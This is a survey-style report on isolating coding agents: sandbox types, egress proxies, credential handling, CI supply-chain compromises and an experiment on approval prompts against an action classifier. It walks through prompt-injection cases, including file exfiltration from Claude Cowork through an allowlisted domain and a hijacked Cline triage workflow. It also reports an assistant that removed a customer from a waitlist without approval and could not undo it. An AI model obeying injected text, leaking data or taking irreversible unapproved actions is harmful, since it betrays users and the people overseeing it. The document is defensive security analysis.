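Docker lets developers choose how the agent receives their files. With a direct mount, the agent edits the real project folder and its changes appear on the host at once. This is convenient for the login repair, but nothing protects the folder itself from the agent. Docker advises developers to review the result as they would a stranger's contribution, including the hooks, which Git's usual list of changes leaves out. In clone mode, the agent edits a private copy and the developer fetches the changes afterwards. The agent can't alter the original repository, but it can still read everything in it, including any password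 files the developer keeps in the project folder.

Other connections cross the boundary. Programs in a Docker sandbox can write text to the host's clipboard, and some of the agent's tools run on the host. Prasakis (2026) accepts similar risks in *SideKernel*, a microVM sandbox for macOS, to make it feel like the user's own machine. SideKernel shares the current folder automatically, so an agent could destroy everything in it. It also makes any network service started inside the virtual machine available on the host, which saves developers work but would expose a malicious service.

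Prasakis compared five such products on 23 tests of convenience features, such as sharing files and keeping installed packages between sessions. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. Prasakis built SideKernel and chose the tests, which checked whether features existed and did not measure security.

Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs, but leaves open how Seatbelt compares, because that depends on which attacks the user expects. A program running under Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, but the kernel also enforces a detailed policy on what the program can access. A microVM with the whole home folder mounted could expose more files than a strict Seatbelt profile, even though the microVM's boundary is harder to break.

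### Comparing the costs

| Mechanism | Shares with the host | Blocks | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel, installed tools and often most readable files | Writes, connections and system calls outside the policy | About 5 ms at start-up for Sandlock |
| Container | Kernel and mounted folders | Access to other files and processes | About 44 times Sandlock's total time for a simple command in Docker |
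| gVisor | Mounted folders and a limited set of host system calls | Direct use of the host's kernel | Little for calculation, more for small file and network operations |
| MicroVM | Hypervisor, mounted folders and chosen connections | Direct use of the host's kernel and other files | Low hundreds of milliseconds to start Firecracker |

These figures come from different machines and tests, so they give only a rough order. Start-up time matters most when an agent gets a new sandbox for every command. Wang and Zheng's measurements imply that each simple command takes about a quarter of a second in a new Docker container. That adds about ten seconds over 40 short commands, compared with about a fifth of a second for Sandlock. A container or microVM that stays open for the whole task adds its start-up delay only once.

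Preparing the software inside a sandbox can take far longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container with three common Python packages on a machine that did not have its image. The container took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer that contained the packages. Even with an image already on the machine, loading any one of the packages from disk took 1.0 to 7.3 seconds. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox with the package already in memory, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

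Sivaraman and colleagues estimate the start-up time from a snapshot as:

start-up time = 0.32 s + (0.0031 s × snapshot size in megabytes) + time to load missing packages

A 100-megabyte snapshot that contains everything the task needs would be ready in about 0.63 seconds. Adding packages to a snapshot saves time when the agent needs them and wastes it otherwise. The right choice is hard to predict, because in 30.8% of 6,833 recorded sessions the agent imported new packages after its first turn. The Readie system keeps several small snapshots and chooses the one that should start fastest for each piece of code. This makes disposable sandboxes more practical, although Readie isolates code only at the container level.

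### Anthropic's three patterns

Anthropic uses a different kind of boundary in each of three products, depending on where the agent works and who supervises it. In the chat product, the container on Anthropic's servers uses gVisor, mainly to protect Anthropic's own systems and to isolate customers from one another.

Claude Code works on the developer's laptop and needs the project's files and tools there, so Anthropic chose a local process sandbox that adds little delay. The design also relies on the user to judge requests that go beyond the sandbox. Anthropic considers this workable because most users are developers who can understand what a command would do.

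Users of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, may not be able to judge whether a command is safe, so Anthropic put the agent in a full virtual machine, using the hypervisors that come with macOS and Windows. The agent can reach a folder that the user selects and a folder of Claude settings, but nothing else on the host's disk. Users can make a folder read-only, or let Claude change files in it but not delete them. A compromised agent could still damage the files it is allowed to change.

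In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, so no part of the agent outside it could exempt a command from the restrictions. In Claude Code, by contrast, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command. A successful prompt injection or a careless approval could lead that process to run a command without them.

In the sealed design, the entire product stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start, and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and left code execution in the virtual machine, so Claude can now respond when the virtual machine fails.

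Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network connections are available to any code the agent runs. That argument is reasonable for code, but the loop also reads untrusted text and now runs on the host, so the design depends on the loop sending every command to the virtual machine. Anthropic also moved local tool servers, programs that give Claude extra abilities, onto the host. They had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine, and some needed local databases that they couldn't reach from there. The virtual machine therefore no longer confines these servers. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow.

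### What security software can see

Many companies run endpoint detection and response software, which watches the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. This software couldn't monitor Cowork because the hypervisor that isolated Claude from the host also kept the host's security software out of the virtual machine. From the host, all the activity in the virtual machine looked like a single process.

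If a compromised package ran inside the virtual machine, the company's monitoring software could miss the file changes and new processes that would normally reveal it. Cowork lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

Process sandboxes largely avoid the problem because the agent's commands remain ordinary processes on the host. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes how Windows can tag an agent's processes so that security staff can tell the agent's actions from the user's. With session isolation, the agent has its own account, and Windows attributes everything the agent does to that account.

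Designers of stronger boundaries have to build monitoring themselves. gVisor has a feature that can look for signs of compromise within the sandbox. Tracekit Box keeps a signed record of each command the host starts, each outgoing connection and each file change that returns to the project. But Ghosh notes that it doesn't separately record the processes a command starts inside the machine, unless they try to send something out. An investigator could see that a test run contacted an unexpected address but not know which package was responsible. Of the five products Prasakis compared, only Docker Sandboxes showed users which internet domains the sandbox had contacted.

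### What the designers tested

Designers test their sandboxes mostly to check that the rules work as written. Sandlock passed all ten of Wang and Zheng's checks, which included attempts to read and write outside the permitted folders and to contact an address not on the allowed list. Ghosh reports that Tracekit Box passed 13 checks of the complete system. Automated tests with malformed input found nine problems, which Ghosh fixed.

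Such tests catch broken rules and some programming errors, but they don't simulate a skilled attacker who keeps trying new approaches. Both papers also limit their security claims. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws and recommend a microVM when hostile users share a machine. Tracekit Box assumes the host is secure and doesn't yet use an extra layer of confinement that Firecracker provides around each microVM.

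The software developer Simon Willison complains that sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He praises Anthropic's account of its sandboxes as an exception. Anthropic writes that the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp have been dependable in practice, and that the component that failed was a network proxy it had built itself.

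## How network access and credentials are kept from an agent

The proxy that failed at Anthropic was an egress control, a limit on which outside systems an environment can send data to. Even a tightly confined agent has to reach the service that runs its model, and it often needs a package registry and a code host too. Many of these services require a password or token. Designers therefore have to decide where the agent may send data and how it can use an account without holding the password or token itself.

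### Why file limits and network limits need each other

To leak a secret, an agent has to read it and send it somewhere. Removing either ability completely would prevent the leak, but a working agent needs some of both. An agent that repairs login code must read the project, and projects often contain secrets. Anthropic's guide to deploying agents securely lists ten kinds of file to remove or clean before sharing a code folder, including local settings with database passwords, package registry tokens and private keys. The agent also has to send its prompts to a model, which usually means sending data off the machine.

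Developers can narrow each ability, and the combination determines what a compromised agent could leak:

| | Can contact any address | Can contact only approved services |
|---|---|---|
| Can read secrets | Can send them to anyone | Can send them only through an approved service |
| Cannot read secrets | Can still send out the project's code | Can send the project's code only through an approved service |

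The file and network limits also protect each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without a file limit, a compromised agent could escape the sandbox and gain network access. The network limit can also stop the agent from downloading malware.

Filtering files by name only partly keeps credentials from an agent. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*, when a developer sends a project that isn't on GitHub to a cloud session, Claude Code on most systems leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest credentials. But the upload includes the project's history, so the session still receives the committed version of any password file.

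### A request through an egress proxy

Suppose the login tests need a missing package, and the agent runs a command to install it. In the design that Anthropic uses for Claude Code's sandbox and recommends for containers, the request takes this route:

1. The sandbox has no direct network connection. The package manager can reach only a local channel that leads to a proxy outside the sandbox.
2. The package manager asks the proxy to connect it to the registry's domain.
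3. The proxy looks for the domain on its allowlist. If the domain is there, the proxy opens the connection. If it isn't, the proxy refuses, or in Claude Code asks the user whether to allow it.
4. The package manager and the registry exchange encrypted data through the proxy, which can log the connection.

The lack of a direct connection in step 1 matters as much as the list, because some programs don't follow network settings. OpenAI's first Windows sandbox relied on programs to follow them. Anthropic's guide gives the example of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, whose built-in function for web requests ignores proxy settings by default. If the proxy is the only way out, such a program fails to connect.

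An allowlist also has to cover every kind of traffic. Docker sends all outgoing TCP connections, which carry most web traffic, through a proxy on the host. It blocks UDP, another common kind of traffic, unless the user enables it, and applies the same network policy to domain name lookups. The filtering software can also have faults, as it did in Vercel Sandbox.

Because the traffic is encrypted, the proxy in step 4 can identify the domain an agent contacts but can't read the exchange, so it can't distinguish downloading a package from publishing one. A team can install a proxy that decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again. The sandbox must then trust the proxy's certificate, a digital document used to verify a server's identity, and Anthropic's guide warns that managing these certificates adds complexity. Some teams shorten the list instead, for example by using a package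 mirror, as OpenAI did in a test environment.

### Files that left Claude Cowork through an approved domain

Claude Cowork had an allowlist from the start. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that it was meant to protect users from prompt injections that steal their data. The list included the domain of Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use its models and other services, because Cowork can't work without the API.

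In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, the security company PromptArmor showed that files could leave through that domain. A prompt injection in the user's folder led Claude to upload other files from the folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The virtual machine kept Claude away from the rest of the computer, but anything in the shared folder was exposed. The proxy applied its rule correctly, since the destination was on the list. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* attributes the attack to known but unresolved isolation flaws. Anthropic lists the case among the risks it missed.

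Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because an allowed domain gives the agent every function that anyone can reach through it. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. An allowed domain grants far more than Hardy's capability, which gave access to one particular file, and the agent may need only a small part of what the domain permits. For example, a team that allows a code host so that its agent can download a library may also be allowing uploads to any account on that host.

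Anthropic's fix checks whose credentials a request carries as well as its destination. A new proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that session. It rejects requests with anyone else's key and blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the sender's behalf.

Anthropic couldn't do this check on its own servers, where a request from Cowork looks like one from any other program. The request's origin is visible only inside the virtual machine. But code running there can more easily attack a control placed inside the machine. Anthropic writes that two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if the agent gained full administrator rights in the virtual machine, because they sit outside its kernel. The other four depend on that kernel.

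The fix covers only Anthropic's own API. For any other domain on the list, a team has to find out what the service allows and add its own checks. Logs are a poor substitute for these checks because they record this kind of theft as a successful, authorised request. The credentials in Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise were also sent out by a permitted route.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

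Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company moved credentials out of the sandbox in a hosted service for long-running agents. At first, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the service's credentials. An attacker only had to use a prompt injection to get Claude to read its own environment, and could then have used the exposed tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions.

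Anthropic moved the tokens to where the sandbox couldn't access them. It did not think limiting what each token allowed was enough on its own, because that requires a guess about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and the guess becomes less safe as models improve. When Claude uses an outside tool, it calls a proxy, which identifies the session, fetches the right credential from a separate store and makes the request. Neither the sandbox nor the harness ever holds the credential.

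Encryption complicates this design, since a proxy can't add a key to a message it can't read. Anthropic's guide suggests either having the proxy decrypt the traffic or giving the agent a tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request itself. The tool avoids decryption, but someone has to write or install one for each service.

A process that can't copy a private key may still be able to use it. By default, Docker Sandboxes connect programs in the microVM to the developer's SSH agent, a helper program on the host that holds private keys. The keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can use them through the helper to log in to a server or sign data. If one of the keys gives access to production, a process may be able to log in there while the sandbox is running, provided the network policy allows the connection.

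A safer proxy also checks what each request would do. Claude Code on the web uses such a proxy for Git. Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub credential on its own servers and gives the session's virtual machine a short-lived substitute. When the agent pushes the login fix, the proxy verifies the substitute and checks that the repository and branch match the session's settings. If they do, it attaches the real credential and sends the push to GitHub.

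Short lifetimes limit the damage if a credential leaks. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls long-lived keys the quickest way to get an agent working. It warns that anyone who obtains one can use it, and that developers often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs. The post recommends tokens that expire soon and work only for particular services and actions. Some newer tokens also require senders to prove they hold a separate secret, so a stolen token is useless by itself.

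A short-lived token still needs a narrow scope, because a thief could use it before it expires. It also helps if administrators can cancel the token without disrupting anyone else. Cowork gives each virtual machine its own limited token, which Anthropic can revoke while the user stays logged in.

### A general token and a narrow one

In a hypothetical version of the login repair, the developer's general token gives access to 40 repositories with ten branches each and lasts 90 days. The simplest set-up puts that token in the sandbox. With these measures, a proxy holds a token for one repository and accepts pushes to one branch, while the sandbox holds a substitute token that works only at the proxy and expires after two hours.

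| | General token in the sandbox | Narrow token behind a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Code the agent can read | 40 repositories | 1 repository |
| Branches the agent can change | 400 | 1 |
| Where a stolen credential works | Anywhere | Only at the proxy |
| How long it works | Up to 90 days | Up to 2 hours |

Both set-ups let the agent deliver the fix. With the general token, an agent that misread an instruction could delete branches in projects unrelated to the login code. The narrow token limits the damage it could do through Git to a single branch, which a colleague can reject or delete.

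The agent could still put a back door in the branch it is allowed to change, and if a build runner automatically tests every new branch, that code runs with the runner's permissions. The agent could also send the repository's code out through another approved domain. If the fault is in a shared library in a different repository, the agent can't fix it without more access.

Claude Code on the web falls between the two columns. Anthropic lets a session push only to the branch it is working on. But according to its documentation, a session can reach any repository that the connected GitHub account can see, even if the team has installed Claude's GitHub app on only a few. For the invented company, the first row would still be 40. To reduce that number, the team has to restrict the account's access on GitHub.

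### Whose account an agent should use

An agent can use its user's account or have its own. Using the user's account takes the least effort, and it is what happens when a developer starts an agent on a laptop. It also limits the agent to what its user could do. Separate accounts are harder to manage, particularly when one agent creates others for small tasks. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, note that such agents may exist too briefly for permanent credentials to be practical.

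A separate account can also let people do things through the agent that they couldn't do themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives two invented examples, both modern versions of Hardy's confused deputy. In one, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's broad rights to approve payments. In the other, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks a software-update agent to delete firewall logs, and the agent does so because its own permissions allow it.

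The main reason to give an agent its own account is accountability. When an agent uses a developer's login, the code host records the agent's actions as the developer's, and an investigator may be unable to tell them apart. NIST compares this to sharing a password, which security staff have long discouraged. An agent's own account can also have fewer rights than its user's, and an administrator can close it without locking the user out. The separate Windows accounts that Codex uses provide some of these benefits on a single computer.

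A third arrangement combines the two. Bengio and colleagues cite a proposal from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, for agents to act "on behalf of" their users. The agent proves its own identity and shows what its user has authorised it to do. A service can then allow an action only if both the user's rights and the agent's narrower permission cover it. In the developer example, the agent could change only the one branch named in its permission, even though the developer may change 400, and the log would record which agent acted for whom. In the firewall case, the service would block the deletion because the employee had no right to make it, even though the agent's account allowed it.

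This arrangement answers the main objection to each of the others, and official advice tends to support it. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that runs them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and be listed in a register, with unlisted agents denied access. Anthropic has not settled the question for agents that work across several platforms, but it also expects the answer to be a blend.

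The agencies' other advice is stricter than common practice. They recommend that credentials expire when the job ends, that permissions be checked again at every request, and that agents be barred from changing their own privileges. They tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Publishing software or changing production systems would seldom qualify. The guidance draws on established security practice and hypothetical scenarios, so it doesn't show how much each measure reduces harm from agents.

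The agencies also want a person to approve actions whose failure would have serious consequences, such as sending data out of the network. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests begin to approve them automatically. A narrow allowlist reduces the number of requests because the proxy can handle routine connections without involving a person.

An agent needs limits on what it can do as well as its own identity. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to a news report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it couldn't undo the removal. A separate identity would have made these changes easier to trace, but preventing them would have required a limit on what the assistant could change in the booking system.

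NIST is still working out how to apply existing identity standards to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a demonstration project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and listed software development among its possible uses. They asked how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to decide whether a user may see the result when an agent combines data from several sources. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a summary of the responses and still invites comments, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It has not yet produced the practical guide that the project is meant to deliver.

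## Build systems and packages: separation in design and under attack

When the build runner tests an agent's branch, it runs the login fix with its own permissions, which often include permission to publish software. It also runs code from the packages the project installs and, in an open-source project, may run changes proposed by strangers. An attacker who takes over a runner that can publish software may be able to send malicious code to everyone who installs that software. Nx, a set of build tools that attackers compromised in August 2025, had about 6 million installations a week, according to *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account of the attack for the project.

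### How modest access becomes the right to publish

Most of the attacks described here involved GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. A project defines its automated jobs in workflow files, and events such as a new pull request (a proposed code change) start these jobs. An agent that can edit a workflow, a build script or a test can change what the runner does, even if the agent itself is tightly sandboxed.

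*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* tests this risk on a small scale, using an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and pipeline scripts that leaked secrets. Secrets leaked in all ten runs without a safeguard and in none of the ten runs with a policy check, and the agent completed its task every time. Because the test used one model and an artificial scenario, it shows that such leaks can happen but not how often they do.

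According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the makers of Cline, a coding agent, added a workflow in December 2025 in which Claude sorted the problem reports that users submit on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and Claude could run shell commands while reading it. The workflow's token looked suitably narrow because it could read the repository and edit problem reports but couldn't change code. But the workflow shared a cache (files that builds reuse to save time) with the one that published Cline's nightly releases. Someone who took control of Claude through a prompt injection could use the cache to reach the publishing credentials.

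The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, but Cline acted only after Khan made it public on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. Eight days later, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed an unrelated, harmless program. The release stayed up for about eight hours.

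Cline's plugin for JetBrains editors was never at risk, because it had its own repository and credentials. Cline has since removed its AI sorting workflows and stopped using caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. It now considers giving a shell to a model that reads strangers' text in a build pipeline "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

### Which step each defence interrupts

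Attackers usually gain a foothold in one project, steal credentials and use them to spread malware to others. GitHub, which owns npm, writes that no single security feature can stop this whole sequence. The main defences interrupt different steps:

| Defence | What it interrupts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disposable runners | Malicious code staying on a machine for the next job | Secrets in the current job and storage that jobs share |
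| Read-only default tokens | Using a hijacked job to change the repository | Anything the job can reach without its token |
| Separate jobs for testing and publishing | Test code reading publishing credentials | Tampered files that the publishing job accepts |
| Pinned dependencies | A dependency changing without notice | Versions that were already malicious |
| Disabled install scripts | Code running as soon as a package arrives | Code that runs when a program or test uses the package |
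| A delay before adopting new versions | Installing malware before anyone has detected it | Malware that stays hidden for longer than the delay |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Using a stolen credential days later | Malicious code inside the job that may publish |
| Signed build records | Passing off a package built elsewhere as official | Malicious packages from the official pipeline |

Cline's case shows why disposable runners and read-only tokens need support from other controls. Claude ran on a disposable runner with a read-only token, but the shared cache outlasted the runner and did not depend on the token. In June 2026 GitHub restricted less trusted workflows' ability to change a cache that other workflows use. It also changed its standard tool for fetching code so that, by default, workflows with elevated rights no longer fetch outsiders' code in the situations attackers most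 often exploit.

Separating jobs matters because a credential is exposed to everything that runs in the same job. On 31 March 2026, a workflow that OpenAI used to sign its macOS apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a popular JavaScript library. The workflow had access to the certificate that lets a Mac verify that an app comes from OpenAI. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that the certificate probably didn't leak, partly because of when the job loaded it and the order of the job's steps, but OpenAI replaced it anyway. If the signing had run in a separate job that installed no outside packages, the certificate's safety would not have depended on timing.

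OpenAI traced the root cause to the workflow's settings, which referred to an outside component by a floating tag, a label that the component's owner can move to new code at any time. A commit hash is safer because it identifies one exact version. The settings also lacked a minimum age for new packages.

### Slowing down package installation

For sixteen years, installing an npm package could run scripts that its publisher had included. The attackers in several of the cases here used such scripts, which run before anyone has used the package. Gooding (2026) reports in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* that version 12 of npm's installation tool became generally available on 8 July 2026. This version blocks dependencies' scripts unless the project has approved them. The approvals go in a project file, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). A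 coding agent can usually edit that file, so a team should review changes to it as carefully as changes to the code.

Some packages don't work without their scripts, so teams will have to approve a few scripts. The login tests still need a sandbox, because a malicious package can run its code when the tests use it.

A waiting period is likely to work because people often detect malicious releases quickly. In May 2026, outsiders noticed malicious packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, within about 20 minutes. The malicious Nx packages were available for four hours and Cline's for eight. A one-day delay would have been long enough in all three cases. According to Robert, the package manager pnpm has enforced a 24-hour delay by default since April 2026, while npm has offered one since February but leaves it off by default. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, waits three days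 before proposing a routine update but proposes security fixes immediately.

Malware can be found even if everyone waits to install a new package version, because automated scanners can examine it without anyone installing it in a real project. GitHub scans every version published on npm. Agents make the delay more useful, because they can choose and install a package in seconds. The package manager or an internal package mirror should enforce the delay, so that it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

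### Publishing without a stored password

In September 2025 a worm named Shai-Hulud spread through npm by stealing credentials and using them to publish infected versions of more packages. GitHub removed over 500 compromised packages. In response, *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (GitHub, 2025) limits publishing tokens to seven days and encourages projects to stop using stored tokens.

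The alternative is trusted publishing, in which a project's maintainers specify in the registry which workflow may publish their package. When that workflow runs, the build service gives it a short-lived token that proves its identity, and the registry accepts the token in place of a stored credential. The project's settings therefore contain no publishing token for an attacker to steal.

Trusted publishing shifts the risk to the workflow and to the companies that run build services. Robert objects that it works only with the large services and makes the security of the whole system depend on a few providers. The registry's own checks can fail too. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports a flaw in npm's implementation that exposed more than 1,500 packages.

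In May 2026, npm introduced staged publishing as an option. The pipeline can upload a new version, but nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second form of authentication. An attacker who controls the pipeline can't publish alone, though a maintainer who expects a routine release may approve a malicious one.

### What a signed build record proves

Provenance is a record of how a package came to exist: which platform built it, from what source and by what process. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a public framework that grades these records and the systems that produce them. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above having no protection:

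- **Level 1** requires a provenance record. It helps a team catch mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the source, but an attacker can easily forge it.
- **Level 2** requires a hosted build platform to create and sign the record. This protects against tampering after the build.
- **Level 3** also requires the platform to stop builds from influencing one another and to keep signing secrets away from the build's own steps. This protects against tampering during the build.

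Npm's built-in provenance meets Level 2. It can expose an impostor's package, because the impostor can't produce a signed record showing that the package was built from the real project's source. But the signature doesn't establish that the source was harmless or that nobody interfered with the build. The record also helps only if someone checks it and rejects packages that fail.

### Nx and Amazon Q

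The attack on Nx succeeded because control of its repository was enough to publish its packages. A workflow that checked the titles of pull requests let outsiders run code with the repository's rights, and the workflow's token could also change the repository. GitHub had made read-only tokens the default for new repositories in February 2023, but it hadn't changed the setting for existing repositories such as Nx's.

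Branch protection stopped the faulty workflow from writing directly to the main branch, according to the maintainers' advisory (OSV, 2025). But the publishing workflow, which had access to the npm token, could also run from other branches. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Nx Packages in s1ngularity* (2025), the maintainers had removed the faulty workflow from the main branch almost as soon as they learned of the danger, but this did not prevent the attack.

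Attackers published 19 malicious versions of NX packages. An install script searched users' computers for sensitive data, tried to use AI tools already installed there, such as Claude and Gemini, and posted what it found in public GitHub repositories. Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* reports that the stolen data was public for more than nine hours and that criminals and researchers downloaded it. A coding agent with broad access to a laptop can therefore be useful to malware that arrives by another route.

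The malicious packages had no provenance, so the Nx team could tell they hadn't come from its pipeline, but npm installed them anyway. Nx has since adopted trusted publishing, and a person must approve each release with two-factor authentication. Outside contributors need approval before their changes can start a pipeline, and Nx's tools check the provenance of the latest version before running it.

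A month earlier, an attacker had put malicious code into the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes this to a GitHub token with excessive access in the build configuration. The attacker used the token to add the code to the extension's repository, and the release process automatically sent it to users. The code failed to run only because of a syntax error. AWS replaced the credentials and released a clean version.

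Signed provenance would not have exposed this release, because Amazon's pipeline built it from Amazon's own repository. A narrower token could have stopped the attacker from changing the source, and a required review could have caught the change before release. The underlying weakness, according to AWS (2025), was that its build service could expose a repository token if a project lacked adequate repository controls and credential limits. After researchers demonstrated another misconfiguration, AWS (2026) audited its other open-source repositories and added protections to builds that hold credentials in memory.

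### TanStack's valid signatures

On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. The malware was part of a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, which spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. TanStack already used trusted publishing, which Nx adopted after its own attack, but this was not enough because the attackers took over a job that was allowed to publish. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that they never stole an npm token.

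SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) identifies three failures of separation. A workflow ran outsiders' code with the repository's rights, that workflow could alter a cache that the release workflow used, and code inside the release job could reach the job's publishing identity. A cache had also been the weak point at Cline three months earlier.

The malicious packages carried valid provenance that listed the correct repository and workflow. SLSA argues that a Level 3 platform would have prevented the attack by isolating the cache and the signing identity. That claim follows from what Level 3 requires, but SLSA acknowledges that its framework does not cover the unsafe workflow setting that let the attackers in. GitHub's current route to Level 3 also requires projects to use a shared workflow, and so to trust whoever controls it.

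Two other checks could have revealed the problem. The malware broke TanStack's tests, so the build service marked both release runs as failed even though they had published packages. An alert for failed runs that publish packages could have shortened the exposure. An independent organisation could also have rebuilt the packages from source on its own machines and noticed that they differed from the published ones.

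TanStack removed the unsafe workflow trigger, turned off its build caches and pinned third-party workflow components to exact versions. According to Masiero's *After cyberattacks*, TanStack also planned to let only core maintainers change workflow files. Teams that use coding agents can apply the same rule, so that an agent can change the login code but not the instructions for building and publishing it.

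Malicious packages with valid provenance kept appearing. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten such versions of one package in August. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reports another case in September.

### How far the TanStack malware reached

The malware also reached two OpenAI employees' devices. After the Axios incident, the company had begun to enforce a minimum age for packages, but these devices did not yet have the new settings. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) states that the settings would have prevented the download.

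The attackers got into some of the internal code repositories that the two employees could access and took a limited number of credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that they reached user data or production systems, or altered its software. The employees' limited access helped contain the damage. But the affected repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's apps, so the company had to replace certificates for the second time in two months and ask Mac users to update again.

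Apple's notarisation requirement limited what an attacker could do with OpenAI's macOS certificate. By default, macOS blocks a new app that lacks notarisation, a separate approval from Apple, even if its signature is valid. OpenAI worked to block new notarisations under the old certificate, so a forged app would run only if a user deliberately bypassed the warning.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, suffered a larger theft. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the malware ran on the company's build runners and leaked credentials. The company replaced the credentials it knew about but missed one, and three days later an attacker began using it to copy all its repositories. The attacker demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay. Its customers' production systems were unaffected.

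Cline and Grafana Labs each wrongly believed they had replaced every exposed credential. Short-lived credentials help with this kind of mistake because they expire even if nobody remembers to replace them. Grafana Labs now requires each repository to get short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials from a central service. Cline now tests whether an old credential still works, because the npm page it had relied on showed no active tokens while the exposed one was still valid.

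### Attacks that never become case reports

Published cases are a small and unusual sample. According to GitHub, npm receives more than 30,000 packages a day, and hundreds of them contain malicious code. Few of the malicious ones lead to a detailed public account. A company whose package manager waits a day before installing new releases may never have learned that it avoided the TanStack malware on 11 May, and a blocked install script may leave nothing to investigate. Published cases therefore can't show how many attacks each defence stopped, or how often a compromised runner leads to stolen credentials or a malicious release.

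Attackers' mistakes may also distort the sample, because a more careful attack might never have become public. TanStack acknowledges that the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware hadn't broken its tests.

The cases are even weaker evidence of how often agents cause such compromises. Cline's was the only one in which an agent in the pipeline created the opening. The Nx malware tried to use AI tools after it had arrived. Ordinary weaknesses in software publishing exposed Amazon Q, an AI product, and OpenAI, an AI company.

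## Experiments on who should approve an agent's actions

Cline's sorting workflow let a model run shell commands that nobody checked first. On a developer's laptop, the traditional check is an approval prompt. In March 2026, Anthropic described an alternative for Claude Code, auto mode, in which a second model called the action classifier decides instead of the developer. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

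### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in a test environment and answered approval prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

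They blocked the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Tiredness or habit may explain the fall, but not most of the misses, because testers let through more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session.

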